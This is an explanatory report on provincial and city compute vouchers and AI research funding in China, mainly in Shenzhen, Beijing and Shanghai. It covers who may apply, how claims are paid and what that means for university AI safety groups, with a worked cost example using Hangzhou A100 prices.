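# Provincial and city AI funding and compute vouchers for Chinese universities

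## What are compute vouchers, and who pays for them?

A compute voucher (算力券) is a credit or refund from a local government in China that covers part of the cost of renting AI computing capacity. The user, usually a company and in some places a university, signs a contract with a data centre or cloud operator and trains or runs its models there. A city or provincial office then pays a share of the bill, in many schemes up to half, and the user pays the rest. Chengdu, in the south-west, announced vouchers in 2023. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou now have them too, under rules that differ between cities and change from year to year. Local governments also support AI research through project grants and institutes they set up.

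Jiangxi province's voucher rules, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, define the vouchers as a policy tool that supports renting advanced computing capacity and buying data products. The scheme is open to companies, research institutes and universities, provided that the user has no stake in the provider and did not help to build it. Beijing and Shanghai likewise do not subsidise rent that a user pays to a related party.

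Local research or industry funds pay for the subsidy. Shenzhen uses its science and technology research fund, whose annual total limits how many vouchers the city can give. Beijing uses a fund for advanced industries, according to *算力券政策申报说明*, the guide to the 2026 round from the city's industry bureau (北京市经信局). Beijing caps its refund at 10% to 50% of the compute rent, depending on the type of project, so applicants must find at least half the money elsewhere.

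### Renting computing capacity

Developers train and run AI models on specialised chips, which people in the Chinese industry call cards, and data centres rent these out by time. One card rented for one hour is a card-hour. 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), the Shanghai industry commission's call for voucher applications, gives a sample claim in which an imaginary developer rents 128 cards for 90 days. That makes 11,520 card-days, or 276,480 card-hours. The developer's five training runs use 10,190 of the card-days, about 88%. Reviewers may ask to see the computer log for any run, with start and end times to the second.

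Shenzhen accepts vouchers only at data centres that can supply at least 300 petaflops, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), the city's rules for providers. One petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The rules specify FP16, arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, because the same chip does fewer operations per second at higher precision. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at about 0.3 petaflops at FP16, so the threshold corresponds to roughly a thousand A100s.

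A laboratory that buys chips pays for all of them at the start, then has to house, power and maintain them whether or not it has a model to train. A team that needs 128 cards for one three-month experiment would leave them idle for much of the year. TechRadar's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups* makes the point about upfront cost for young companies. It also applies to university laboratories, though a university, unlike a start-up, can spread the cost of a machine over many departments.

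Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Southeast University have built their own computing centres, and Sichuan University built one with the telecoms company China Unicom, according to *大学开始发Token了，算力平台成高校“新基建”* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Under a rule like Jiangxi's, a university could not claim a voucher for renting from a centre it had helped to build.

Universities have also begun to give out computing allowances. Since September 2026, Tsinghua University has offered students and staff a "compute voucher 2.0" worth 1,000 yuan each (张, 2026, *高校向学生发Token*). The name is confusing because the university, not the city of Beijing, issues the voucher, for use on its own computing services. The sum is also much smaller than those involved in Shenzhen's city vouchers, which apply to contracts worth at least 500,000 yuan a year. Other campuses give allowances in tokens,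 the small units of text in which AI companies meter the use of a model. The University of Science and Technology of China allows each person 100 million tokens a day. Such an allowance suits coursework and ordinary queries to an existing model, but training a new model requires access to chips.

### How vouchers began

Chinese cities already had innovation vouchers, credits that organisations spend on research services from outside suppliers. Shenzhen calls its compute vouchers "training vouchers" (训力券), and 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024) cites the city's 2020 rules for innovation vouchers as a legal basis for the 2024 round.

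Chengdu's vouchers came earlier, and OpenGov Asia's *Revolutionising AI and High Performance Computing* (2023) called them the first of their type in China. They were worth up to 10 million yuan a year at the city's AI computing centre and national supercomputing centre, and the city named universities among the intended users. Because this early scheme included universities, a government that leaves them out of its own scheme is choosing to do so. Nanjing's AI computing centre also tried vouchers in 2023, but measured them in hours. Each was good for 24 to 96 hours, which made it more like a free trial than a research subsidy, according to a 2024 report in the newspaper 现代快报.

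The central government took up the idea at the end of that year, when five national authorities, including the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a plan for a national computing network, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). *From Vouchers to Visas*, a survey of Chinese AI subsidies by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, reports that the plan included compute vouchers. The wider programme builds large data centres in western China, where energy is plentiful, while the vouchers help users pay for capacity.

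At least 17 city governments had promised vouchers by March 2024, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*. The vouchers were typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, and the cities presented them as help for start-ups. American export controls had made advanced Nvidia chips scarce, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were keeping most of theirs for internal use and important customers. A voucher lowers the price of renting chips but doesn't increase the supply, so it could do little for a user who couldn't find any to rent.

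Chengdu had a compute voucher scheme more than a year before December 2024, the date that Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* gives for the first vouchers. The article links them to a national policy on data labelling, the work of annotating data so that models can learn from it. That policy, NDRC's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of the Data Labeling Industry* (2025), is dated 26 December 2024.

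Besides compute vouchers, local governments offer model vouchers (模型券), which help organisations pay to use another company's AI model, and data vouchers, which help them pay for training data. Many local governments began issuing model vouchers in 2024. Shanghai put all three into one package in July 2025, with 600 million yuan for compute, 300 million for models and 100 million for data (上海市经济信息化委, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, 2025). By 2026 the city was also calling its model voucher a token voucher.

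Compute vouchers help pay for the chips a research group rents to train its own model or study the inner workings of a downloadable one. They do not cover the fees for testing a company's model over the internet. Shenzhen's 2024 vouchers also paid for model services, but only for developing and promoting applications, and the city ended that coverage in 2025.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), issued in August, calls for AI in nearly every part of the economy and sets a target of over 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Local officials now cite the initiative when they announce vouchers, which helps explain why so many of the rules favour products and applications.

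### Which governments pay, and through which offices

Below the central government, China has provinces, then cities, then districts. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of provinces. Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, and Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang. Any of these levels can offer vouchers, and one rental contract may qualify for vouchers from several of them.

In Beijing, vouchers can involve national, city and district governments. The city's "sub-centre", in its east, drafted a voucher scheme in October 2025, *关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, which would cover up to 30% of a contract, with a limit of 500,000 yuan per company a year. The sub-centre would also recommend its applicants for city and national vouchers. The city's industry bureau limits combined national, city and district subsidies to half of a contract's approved computing cost. Shanghai is more generous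 to small newcomers. Its 2025 measures offer up to 30% from the city, and up to 100% for up to a year where the city and district pay together. Shanghai's districts also check applications before they go to the city commission.

For a university, the type of office that runs a scheme often matters more than the level of government. Industry bureaus, usually named "economy and information technology", develop local companies. Science bureaus fund research, and universities regularly apply to them. In Hangzhou, for example, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (杭州市人民政府办公厅, 2024) assigns each measure to named offices. The science bureau handles research grants, while the industry bureau shares responsibility for subsidising loans to data-centre builders.

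Beijing's and Shenzhen's vouchers follow this pattern. Beijing's industry bureau accepts software, manufacturing and technology service companies and one special class of research institute, but does not list universities. Shenzhen's science bureau (深圳市科技创新局) lists companies, universities and research institutions on equal terms in its *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025). Its 2026 checklist, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, still includes all three.

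The other obstacle is legal form, because most Chinese universities are public institutions (事业单位). According to a translator's note to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Organizing and Launching the Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025), government departments create and lead these non-profit institutions, but the institutions are not government agencies and their employees are not civil servants. Such a university therefore holds a public-institution certificate rather than the business licence a company holds.

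That can decide an application before anyone looks at the research. Shenzhen accepts either document. It also accepts a public institution's approved annual accounts instead of an outside audit, and does not require proof of tax paid from such institutions. The information technology industry bureau of the Yizhuang development zone, in south-east Beijing, runs a 2026 compute subsidy. The application instructions (北京经济技术开发区, 2026) require a company business licence, which a university does not have.

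The type of office is only a guide to whether a university may apply, and the eligibility clause of each round decides it. For example, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (北京经济技术开发区, 2026) opens the same zone's model voucher to companies, public institutions and social organisations.

### Vouchers, grants and institutes

A voucher covers only rented computing, not salaries. The government pays part of the rent after the work is done, and the laboratory needs a budget for the rest.

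Competitive grants are broader. A city invites proposals, picks the winners and often pays in advance. In 2026 Shenzhen's science bureau (深圳市科技创新局) offered up to 30 million yuan per project for industrial research in fields that include AI, and universities may lead the projects (*2026年度深圳市重点产业研发计划项目申请指南*). Applicants must add money of their own. The bureau also gives up to 5 million yuan to set up a city "key laboratory", and it expects universities, research institutes and hospitals to host most of the laboratories that do basic research (*2026年度深圳市重点实验室组建资助项目申请指南*).

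Cities also set up new-type research institutes (新型研发机构), which are research bodies outside the ordinary university system, often with city funding. Beijing admits them to its voucher program as a special class. Under Shanghai's 2025 measures, one such institute can receive up to 500 million yuan over three to five years, nearly as much as the 600 million yuan the city set aside for all its compute vouchers. Counting only vouchers could therefore miss most of what a city spends on academic AI.

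### What counts as AI safety

An academic AI safety group is a university team that works on one or more of these problems: getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment), making it behave reliably under unusual and hostile inputs (robustness), studying what happens inside it (interpretability), testing it for dangerous capabilities such as help with building weapons, and preventing misuse.

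Content security is a narrower term that means keeping a model's output within Chinese law and censorship rules. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for it because they must register public-facing models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Voucher rules can add to this incentive. Yizhuang's model voucher, for example, covers only models that the regulator has on file.

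The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it in several senses in these schemes. Beijing's industry bureau refuses to subsidise computing equipment that national authorities have flagged as a 安全 hazard. Shenzhen's science bureau asks applicants in any field to follow the relevant laws if their work touches on the 安全 of biological or information technology. Shanghai's 2025 measures come closest to addressing AI safety. They cover up to half the cost, capped at 20 million yuan, of platforms that work on 安全 governance in frontier areas of AI. That wording could equally cover tests for dangerous capabilities or a content filter.

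Some research serves both AI safety and content security. A prompt that gets a model to give instructions for a weapon may also get it to discuss a banned political topic, and the same defence may stop both. A university team that studies why such prompts work is doing AI safety research, even if its sponsor cares mainly about censorship, while a team that only compiles lists of forbidden terms is doing content security.

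## How does a voucher work, from contract to payment, in Shenzhen?

Universities can apply for Shenzhen's training vouchers. The city gives a successful applicant a quota, which covers part of the applicant's bill at an approved data centre. Once the computing is finished, the data centre, rather than the university, claims that amount from the city.

In the second round of 2025, the city's science bureau, 深圳市科技创新局, required applicants to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting AI computing. Vouchers could cover up to 50% of a contract, with a limit of 10 million yuan per applicant a year. Companies less than a year old could get up to 60%, which might help a new laboratory spin-off but not the university itself. The bureau kept the 50% rate and the 10 million yuan limit in *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), its guide for data centres claiming payment. Eligible applicants may get less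 than these limits if the bureau's research fund runs short.

### Contract first, application second

A university starts by choosing a data centre that 深圳市科技创新局 has approved. The bureau requires a provider to have at least 300 petaflops of computing capacity, a national telecoms licence, a clear price list and a platform that logs how much computing each customer uses. A company from elsewhere can qualify through a branch in Shenzhen. Approvals from the second round of 2025 last until 31 December 2026.

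A public institution can also become a provider, so in principle a university with a big enough computer and a telecoms licence could accept other people's vouchers. But the bureau does not let one organisation both accept and claim vouchers, so none of that university's laboratories could claim them, even for experiments that did not fit on its own computer.

The university then signs a rental contract that describes the planned work and its price. The bureau accepts contracts signed from 9 December 2024 with the first group of data centres to join the scheme, and from 7 April 2025 with the second. The 2026 checklist from 深圳市科技创新局 adds a third group, with contracts accepted from 14 November 2025. Contracts with all three groups must be signed by 31 December 2026, and under the 2025 guide the computing must also be complete by then.

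A university can apply only after it has signed a contract. The Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局) took online applications for the second round of 2025 from 10 October to 10 November. Applicants had to submit the contract, their accounts, a statement of what the computing was for, and their consent to an audit of the computing. The project leader and two main team members also had to provide degree certificates or proof of their professional titles, along with proof that they worked full-time in Shenzhen. The full-time requirement could be a problem for a group whose senior researchers have their main jobs in another city. The bureau charges no fee and rejects applications prepared by paid agents.

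Officials check the application documents, commission a verification and publish the proposed awards for comment before they issue the vouchers. The bureau allows 60 working days (about three months) for this, not counting some steps. A laboratory therefore commits to renting computing power before it knows whether the city will pay half. A laboratory that can't afford the full rent needs a contract that lets it rent less if its application fails.

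### One limit for the whole university

All the laboratories of one university share the 10 million yuan limit. The bureau accepts only independent legal entities, so ordinary laboratories and departments cannot apply separately from their university, and it counts all of an applicant's contracts toward one limit. A research institute with its own legal registration should have a separate limit, even if a university helped to found it. A Shenzhen campus of a university from another city would also need its own registration, because the exception for local branches applies to data centres, not their customers.

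Sharing a voucher may help small groups. The 500,000 yuan minimum applies to the applicant's yearly spending on rented computing, so several laboratories could probably reach it together. The application form is less suited to sharing because it is built around one project with one leader. The bureau has no rule for dividing a quota among laboratories, so the university decides who gets it.

Sharing also means that a late project in one department could block a voucher for another, because the bureau turns away organisations on its lists of overdue project reviews and overdue refunds. Quota left unredeemed at the end of the year carries over, and the bureau appears to count it towards the new year's limit. If so, a university with 4 million yuan unredeemed could apply for only 6 million more.

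### Training counts, but most testing does not

The voucher covers the main stages of building a large model, including pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text or other data, and supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts it with worked examples. It also covers reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The applicant doesn't have to start from scratch, so fine-tuning a model released by another organisation should qualify.

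深圳市科技创新局 pays for inference (running a trained model to get answers) only when it is used to check the interim results of training. The bureau repeats this limit in the redemption rules for data centres.

Suppose a university group downloads another developer's model and runs 50,000 prompts through it to see how often it gives dangerous instructions. This could take a lot of computing, but on a plain reading the voucher does not cover it, because the group has not trained anything. If the group fine-tunes the model to refuse such requests and tests each new version, both the training and the tests should qualify. It is unclear whether running the original model for comparison also qualifies. Any sensible experiment would include that baseline, but it isn't a check on the group's own training.

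The same problem arises for interpretability research, much of which consists of running a trained model and recording what happens inside it. Some interpretability methods also train a small second model on those recordings. The bureau's guides refer to training "large models" (大模型) and do not make clear whether training this smaller model would count.

A group that wrongly assumes its project qualifies may not find out until the data centre claims payment. The data centre has to submit interim training results with its claim, and a project that only tested someone else's model would have none. The bureau also refuses to redeem vouchers used for anything outside the permitted services. By then the group has already used the computing. The bureau's guides do not specify whether the group or the data centre must pay for it, so the rental contract needs to.

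### How the data centre gets paid

The data centre files the claim, not the university. In the first redemption round of 2026, Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) accepted claims from 13 March to 13 April for work completed between 31 July 2024 and 12 April 2026. The data centre confirms the transaction in the bureau's online system and submits its invoices, records of the computing and the training results. It must also show that the customer has paid its own share, for example with a record of the bank transfer.

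The university has to help provide the evidence. In 2024 Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) asked voucher holders for proof that could include their training datasets and algorithms. Since 2025 it has asked for basic facts about the training and its intended use, which are easier for a laboratory with unpublished work to provide.

The payment is capped at the voucher's value or half the final bill, whichever is smaller. The subsidy shrinks if the laboratory uses less computing than planned, and the laboratory pays the full cost of any extra computing once the voucher runs out.

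Each contract can go through redemption only once, so the data centre can't claim a year's subsidy in monthly instalments. Shorter contracts would let it claim sooner. For a long one the wait can be considerable. Take a contract that ran from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026, for which the university applied in the second round of 2025:

- The 60 working days for the application ended in early February 2026, when the contract had less than two months left.
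- The data centre could file its claim after the work finished on 31 March, and had to do so by 13 April.
- The 60 working days for the claim ended in about the second week of July, more than 15 months after the contract began.

The third redemption round of 2025 covered work completed by 30 September. A project that finished a week later had to wait for another round, and the first round of 2026 did not open until March.

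These documents imply that the university pays its half during the contract and the data centre waits for the city's half. A data centre may not want to lend a customer that much for a year. The guides don't stop it from asking for a deposit, or for the full rent with a refund when the city pays, in which case the university would advance the money instead. A public university may find that hard because it might not get the money back, so the payment clause deserves as much attention as the price.

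The data centre and the university must also be independent of each other. In the third round of 2025, 深圳市科技创新局 barred ties of investment, control, joint construction or ownership only if they affected fair trading. The 2026 guide bars such ties whether or not they affect fair trading, so a university that helped to build a data centre can no longer rely on the argument that it paid the normal market price there.

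### Adding district subsidies and research grants

Some of Shenzhen's districts also subsidise computing, mainly for companies. Longgang, in the city's north-east, offers companies up to 30% of their computing fees, capped at 6 million yuan, under *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*. Another set of Longgang measures, *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能高质量发展若干措施*, sets different caps for five company revenue bands and encourages companies to use computing that is local or runs on Chinese chips. The computing subsidy in those measures is for companies, though universities can win awards for developing models.

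The city's science bureau refuses a voucher if the same project has already received other public money for its computing and that money exceeds 50% of the contract. A Longgang company with a 30% subsidy is under that limit, so the rule, read literally, would let it add a 50% city voucher and pay only 20% itself. But the bureau might be stricter about the combined total, and its redemption guide forbids duplicate claims for one project.

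This rule is more likely to affect a university through its research grants. If a laboratory pays its half of the rent from a national grant, that is public money, but at exactly 50% of the contract it does not exceed the limit. However, to redeem the voucher, the data centre has to show that the customer paid with "self-raised funds" (自筹资金). The guide does not define the term, which in Chinese research budgets often means money from outside the government grant. A laboratory that plans to pay from a grant should ask the bureau before signing whether that money qualifies.

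### A worked example

The bureau's guides do not list what approved data centres charge. One public price list, *2026年度杭州电子科技大学超算中心收费标准*, gives 2026 rates for the supercomputing centre at 杭州电子科技大学 (Hangzhou Dianzi University) in Hangzhou. The centre charges the university's own users 3 yuan per card-hour for an Nvidia A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, and outsiders 6 yuan. Jobs at those rates wait in a shared queue. Users can also reserve a card for 1,500 yuan a month, or 3,000 yuan for outsiders, which is cheaper for anyone who needs it for more than 500 hours a month.

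| A100 price in Hangzhou | Eight cards, all year | Cards that 500,000 yuan rents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Own users, 3 yuan an hour | 210,240 yuan | 19 |
| Own users, 1,500 yuan a month | 144,000 yuan | 27 |
| Outsiders, 6 yuan an hour | 420,480 yuan | 9 |
| Outsiders, 3,000 yuan a month | 288,000 yuan | 13 |

A laboratory that rented eight cards, the number in many AI servers, around the clock for a year would spend less than Shenzhen's 500,000 yuan minimum at any of the four prices. It would reach the minimum only at about 7.13 yuan per card-hour or more. At the lowest hourly rate for an A100, 500,000 yuan buys about 167,000 card-hours, far more than many academic projects need.

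Hangzhou's prices are only a rough guide to Shenzhen's. A campus centre can charge less than a commercial one, and a Shenzhen voucher cannot be used in Hangzhou. Commercial compute rents were also rising in the summer of 2026, according to 财联社's *国资下场，“十五五”剑指80000P，深圳福田算力跑出“加速度* (2026). The article relies mainly on Luo Jieping (罗介平) of the rental company 粤港湾智算, who blamed a shortage of advanced chips and expected the rise to continue. Luo's company gains from high rents, and the article gives no price per card-hour.

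The outsiders' rate of 6 yuan is therefore a cautious stand-in for a market price. Suppose that a Shenzhen university group rents 16 A100s for a year at that rate:

- The cards run for 140,160 card-hours, and the contract costs 840,960 yuan.
- The voucher covers up to half, or 420,480 yuan, and the group has to find the other 420,480 yuan.
- If the group uses only 90% of the hours and pays only for those, the bill falls to 756,864 yuan and the city pays at most 378,432 yuan.
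- If the group adds cards and the bill grows by 10%, to 925,056 yuan, the voucher still pays 420,480 yuan and the group's share rises to 504,576 yuan.

With the full voucher, the group pays 3 yuan per card-hour, the same price Hangzhou Dianzi University charges its own researchers without any paperwork. The Hangzhou centre also gives 500 free A100 card-hours for a paper that acknowledges its help and appears in a top-quartile journal, and 10,000 for one in *Nature* or *Science*. A voucher is most useful to a group whose university has no computing centre, or whose experiment is too large for the university's centre.

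The university-wide limit of ten million yuan in vouchers would support 23 projects of this size, or about 380 A100s running all year. Small groups are more likely to have trouble meeting the minimum and paying their half of the rent than reaching this limit.

If market prices rise, the laboratory pays more, and the voucher also grows until the applicant reaches its limit. At 9 yuan per card-hour, the same 16 cards would cost the group 630,720 yuan after the voucher. More supply could eventually lower prices. Futian, the district where 粤港湾智算 operates, told 财联社 that it had over 4,000 petaflops installed, could draw on more than 43,000 in all, and aimed for 80,000 by 2030, when the current five-year plan ends. One of its data centres has an area for research and education.

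### The 2025 overhaul

Shenzhen's first vouchers were smaller but more flexible. In 2024 深圳市科技创新局 limited a university or a small or medium-sized company to 3 million yuan a year, and a larger company to 2 million. The bureau applied the 500,000 yuan minimum only to new companies that wanted the higher 60% rate. A university laboratory with a 200,000 yuan contract could therefore apply in 2024, but by the second round of 2025 it could apply only if it could count other laboratories' spending towards the minimum.

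Before the bureau dropped paid model services in 2025, they qualified for the same 50% subsidy. These services included running a company's model on the customer's own machines or in the cloud, and sending it requests over the internet. The customer had to use the model for an application, so a university that wanted to test it for dangerous behaviour would have had trouble qualifying even then.

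The higher limit was part of a push to attract companies. At a press conference in February 2025, the head of the city's AI industry office promised them vouchers of up to 60% and 10 million yuan, as 环球网's *深圳将发布人形机器人专项政策,企业最高可获得1000万元“训力券”* (2025) reported. Universities remained eligible and gained from the higher limit, but a high limit with a minimum spend suits a company training a big model better than a small academic group.

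### Will there be vouchers in 2027?

The policy behind the current scheme is about to expire. City officials announced it on 18 December 2024, and it took effect immediately for two years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). No renewal notice had turned up by 5 December 2026.

Officials were still using the policy well into its second year. The city's industry bureau, which runs other parts of the policy, revised its procedures for 2026 in *深圳市工业和信息化局打造人工智能先锋城市项目扶持计划操作规程（2026年修订版）*. In June 2026, Bao'an district cited the policy as a basis for its own AI measures, *深圳市宝安区推动人工智能赋能产业创新发展的若干措施*. This shows the policy was in force but doesn't show that the city plans to extend it.

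The best sign of continued support is the city's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, which the science bureau issued with two other bureaus. In it, the city promises more AI computing and support for new models and algorithms, according to 王 (2026), in *深圳新目标！到2028年AI核心产业规模超3000亿元*. The city could keep that promise by renewing the vouchers, building data centres or subsidising them directly. 王 does not mention vouchers.

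A laboratory planning its computing for 2027 therefore can't count on the city to pay half. Even a project that already has a voucher must finish by 31 December 2026. If it finished after 12 April, it missed the cut-off for the first redemption round of 2026, and its data centre can get the city's share only in a later round.

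## Can universities in Beijing and Shanghai claim vouchers?

Universities can't claim Beijing's main voucher, which is only for companies and one kind of research institute. In Shenzhen, by comparison, a university could recover half its computing rent. Universities in Shanghai seem to meet the written conditions, but the application forms are for companies, and no published case of a university winning a voucher there had been found by 5 December 2026. Universities in Beijing can, however, sell computing to small companies that pay partly in vouchers.

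In the main schemes in Beijing and Shanghai, the user normally claims the money, whereas in Shenzhen the data centre does. A laboratory in Beijing or Shanghai would therefore have to pay the full rent first and be partly reimbursed later.

### Beijing's main voucher

Beijing's industry bureau, 北京市经信局, does not list universities as eligible voucher applicants for 2026, nor did it in the two previous years. In 2024 it accepted applications only from software and manufacturing companies, even for scientific research. It paid up to 20% of a contract, with a cap of 2 million yuan per company a year.

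The bureau admitted institutes and technology service companies in 2025, but only for very large projects. 北京市经信局 required at least 80 million yuan of computing for a project to train a large model, and 20 million for one to develop a general-purpose agent. In 2026 it kept a minimum for only one of its four tiers, and gave the institutes the best terms:

- **Research institutes:** up to 50% of the rent, with a limit of 30 million yuan, for AI institutes working on a few topics that the bureau favours.
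- **Large projects:** up to 20%, with a limit of 5 million yuan, for projects that fit national or city industrial plans and have computing contracts worth at least 20 million yuan.
- **Open-source projects:** up to 20%, with a limit of 1 million yuan.
- **New models:** up to 10%, with a limit of 300,000 yuan, for models and agents that developers registered with the authorities after 1 January 2026.

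An applicant can use only one tier. An institute reaches its limit when it spends 60 million yuan on rent, and the developer of a newly registered model reaches its limit when it spends 3 million. A company with a large project gets back at most 4 million yuan if it spends only the minimum.

A university laboratory would be ineligible for the open-source tier, because the bureau does not exempt this tier from its general rule on applicants. The tier otherwise looks the most promising for an academic safety group, since many such groups publish their tools and test sets, and it involves less paperwork. The developer publishes the project on one of several approved platforms, including Alibaba's and Baidu's clouds, and a city agency picks the winners. The platform sends in the contracts and usage records, and the bureau pays the developer directly.

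That leaves the institutes as the main way for academics to benefit from the vouchers. A professor who also works at one could run experiments there, with the institute signing the contract and claiming the refund. The institute would have to rent from an unrelated provider, which the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology (北京市经信局) defines as one that has no shareholding link with the institute, no directors or senior managers in common, no agreement to share revenue or risk, and no administrative or business hierarchy between them. An institute that answers to a university therefore could not claim for computing it rents from that university.

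Research projects could also have trouble with the paperwork. The bureau asks computing users for proof that they have registered a model, and its checklist has no exception for institutes. A team that studies the inner workings of a downloaded model may have no model of its own to register. The project report must also cover the applicant's main business, its revenue over the past three years and how the project compares with similar products.

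Applicants must also provide the contract, an invoice or proof of payment, a statement from the provider and records of the computing they used. The price should be in line with the market. The 2026 round covers only computing delivered between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026, so an applicant with a year-long contract would get a refund for about seven months of it. An applicant that breaks its commitments must repay everything within six months of the bureau's demand.

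### Universities as sellers of computing

Beijing's science and technology commission (北京市科委) runs a separate innovation voucher scheme for small technology companies and start-up teams. Its notice of 21 September, *关于开展首都科技创新券发放工作的通知* (2026), invited them to claim vouchers on a first-come, first-served basis. Recipients spend them at "open units" (开放单位), which are universities, research institutes and companies that let outsiders use their equipment.

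That round included a new "compute innovation voucher" (算力创新券), which covers up to 25% of a contract, according to *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (雷嘉, 2026). A company in a recognised incubator can use up to 500,000 yuan a year, and any other small technology company up to 200,000 yuan. The voucher is valid for up to a year, and experts review every project before the commission pays.

Small companies could already use the commission's ordinary innovation vouchers to rent computing. In April 2026 each voucher was worth up to 50,000 yuan and covered computing for training large models, according to Beijing Daily's *First Batch of 2026 Capital Technological Innovation Vouchers Now Open for Application* (2026). The rules then in force, 北京市科委's *首都科技条件平台与科技创新券实施办法（修订版）*, allowed vouchers to cover up to half the cost of a contract. The new voucher covers a smaller share but also pays for inference, so it may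 be more useful than Shenzhen's to a university spin-off that tests other developers' models.

To sell computing under the new voucher, a university needs at least 300 petaflops of capacity, the same threshold as in Shenzhen. That probably rules out most departmental clusters. The catalogue of open units includes Peking University, Beijing Normal University and the University of Science and Technology Beijing, but the services 雷嘉 describes are laboratory tests, such as magnetic measurements and metal fatigue tests. As of 5 December 2026, no university had been found selling computing under the new voucher. *2026年第一批首都科技条件平台新增开放单位名单* lists the commission's first batch of new open units for 2026, which consists of six companies and Peking University Third Hospital.

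For a university that does qualify, the voucher brings in customers but doesn't pay for its own research. If a company in an incubator rents 2 million yuan of computing from a university centre, for example, the company pays 1.5 million, the city pays 500,000, and the university receives its normal price.

The university can still benefit financially from such sales. Under the rules that applied from October 2023 until Beijing's science and technology commission (北京市科委) revised them in June 2026, voucher income went into the university's general budget. Universities could spend it on laboratories, equipment, training and bonuses for the staff who provided the service. They could put 70% or more of the surplus after costs into those bonuses, which did not count towards the university's annual limit on total pay. The commission also awarded up to 1 million yuan to open units that scored well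 in its yearly assessment.

Under the same rules, the university had to check that the customer qualified, register the contract and claim the money within a month of the contract's end, or the voucher lapsed. A university that wants to sell computing now should check which of these terms the commission kept in 2026.

Under the older rules, a start-up team whose main members were students could claim up to 200,000 yuan a year in vouchers if it had not yet registered a company and had already begun developing or testing a product. That might suit students turning a safety tool into a business, but not a doctoral student with a research question. The commission still invites start-up teams to claim innovation vouchers. It is unclear whether they can get the new compute voucher, because the annual limits 雷嘉 gives are for companies.

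### Public institutions in Yizhuang

The Yizhuang development zone (北京经济技术开发区) has its own voucher, but its rules contradict each other. Under the guide for the first half of 2026, companies, public institutions and social organisations that operate in the zone can apply, which should include a public university with a laboratory there. But as in the previous round, applicants must supply a business licence, which a university lacks, and the zone does not say it will accept another certificate.

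As of 5 December 2026, the zone did not appear to have published a list of recipients that would settle the question. The best evidence of how officials apply the rules comes from the zone's model voucher, which is also open to public institutions under its written rules. In July 2026 the zone launched a website that deducts the model voucher at the time of purchase. The site serves companies and automatically checks their credit records, according to *北京经开区上线全国首个模型券即时补贴平台* (李佳, 2026). Officials plan to add the compute voucher to the site. If they keep the same checks, universities may find it harder to apply than the written rules suggest.

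So a university should probably expect a refusal unless the zone's information technology industry bureau confirms in advance that it will accept another certificate. It is worth asking, because the zone refunds up to 30% of chip rental costs, with a limit of 20 million yuan a year. The zone sets no minimum contract, but it does not pay out sums below 10,000 yuan, so an applicant needs to spend at least about 33,000 yuan on chip rental.

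Location is also an obstacle, because applicants must have fixed premises in the zone and operate there. Most of Beijing's leading universities are in Haidian, on the other side of the city.

Beijing's smaller vouchers are also for companies. 北京市经信局 refunds up to 30% of what a small business spends on approved services, including running and fine-tuning AI models, capped at 200,000 yuan a year. A technology park in Yanqing, a district in the city's north-west, takes up to 50% off the price of using existing models, as 李瑶 reported in *算力补贴直达创业者* (2026). More of these schemes may follow, since in July 2026 the city promised more money for compute vouchers and encouraged districts to try token vouchers, according to 第一财经's *北京：鼓励发展Token（词元）经济 加大算力券等支持力度* (2026).

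### Does "unit" include a university in Shanghai?

Shanghai's industry commission (上海市经济信息化委) calls applicants 单位 ("units"), a term that in Chinese official documents can mean almost any organisation, including a university. The unit must operate lawfully in Shanghai, be able to bear civil liability independently, and have sound finances and a good credit record. A university is a legal person and can meet these conditions. As in Shenzhen, its laboratories cannot apply separately. The project must not have received other subsidies from the city.

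The commission (上海市经济信息化委) used the same wording in another 2026 call, which required both lead and partner organisations to be units with independent civil liability. That call partly aims to help young scientists apply AI to biology, materials and other fields, which suggests that "unit" does not just mean company. The evidence is weak, though, because the call also aims to create new companies.

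Stronger evidence that officials have companies in mind comes from the Zhangjiang AI town, a cluster of AI companies in Pudong that runs its own voucher rounds under the same 2025 city measures. For the second quarter of 2026, 上海市张江科学城建设管理办公室's *关于2026年第2季度张江AI创新小镇“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”专项政策受理工作的通知* (2026) limited the vouchers to companies that register, operate and pay tax inside the town. A company that moves its registration away before the payment arrives loses the money.

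第一财经's *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴，推广发放“算力券”“模型券”“语料券”* (2026) quotes the computing section of a private investment plan that Shanghai's development and reform commission issued in August 2026. The plan offers subsidies to private companies that rent computing, but merely encourages universities to use data centres built by private companies and others. This does not prove that universities are ineligible for the voucher, since a plan on private investment would naturally focus on companies.

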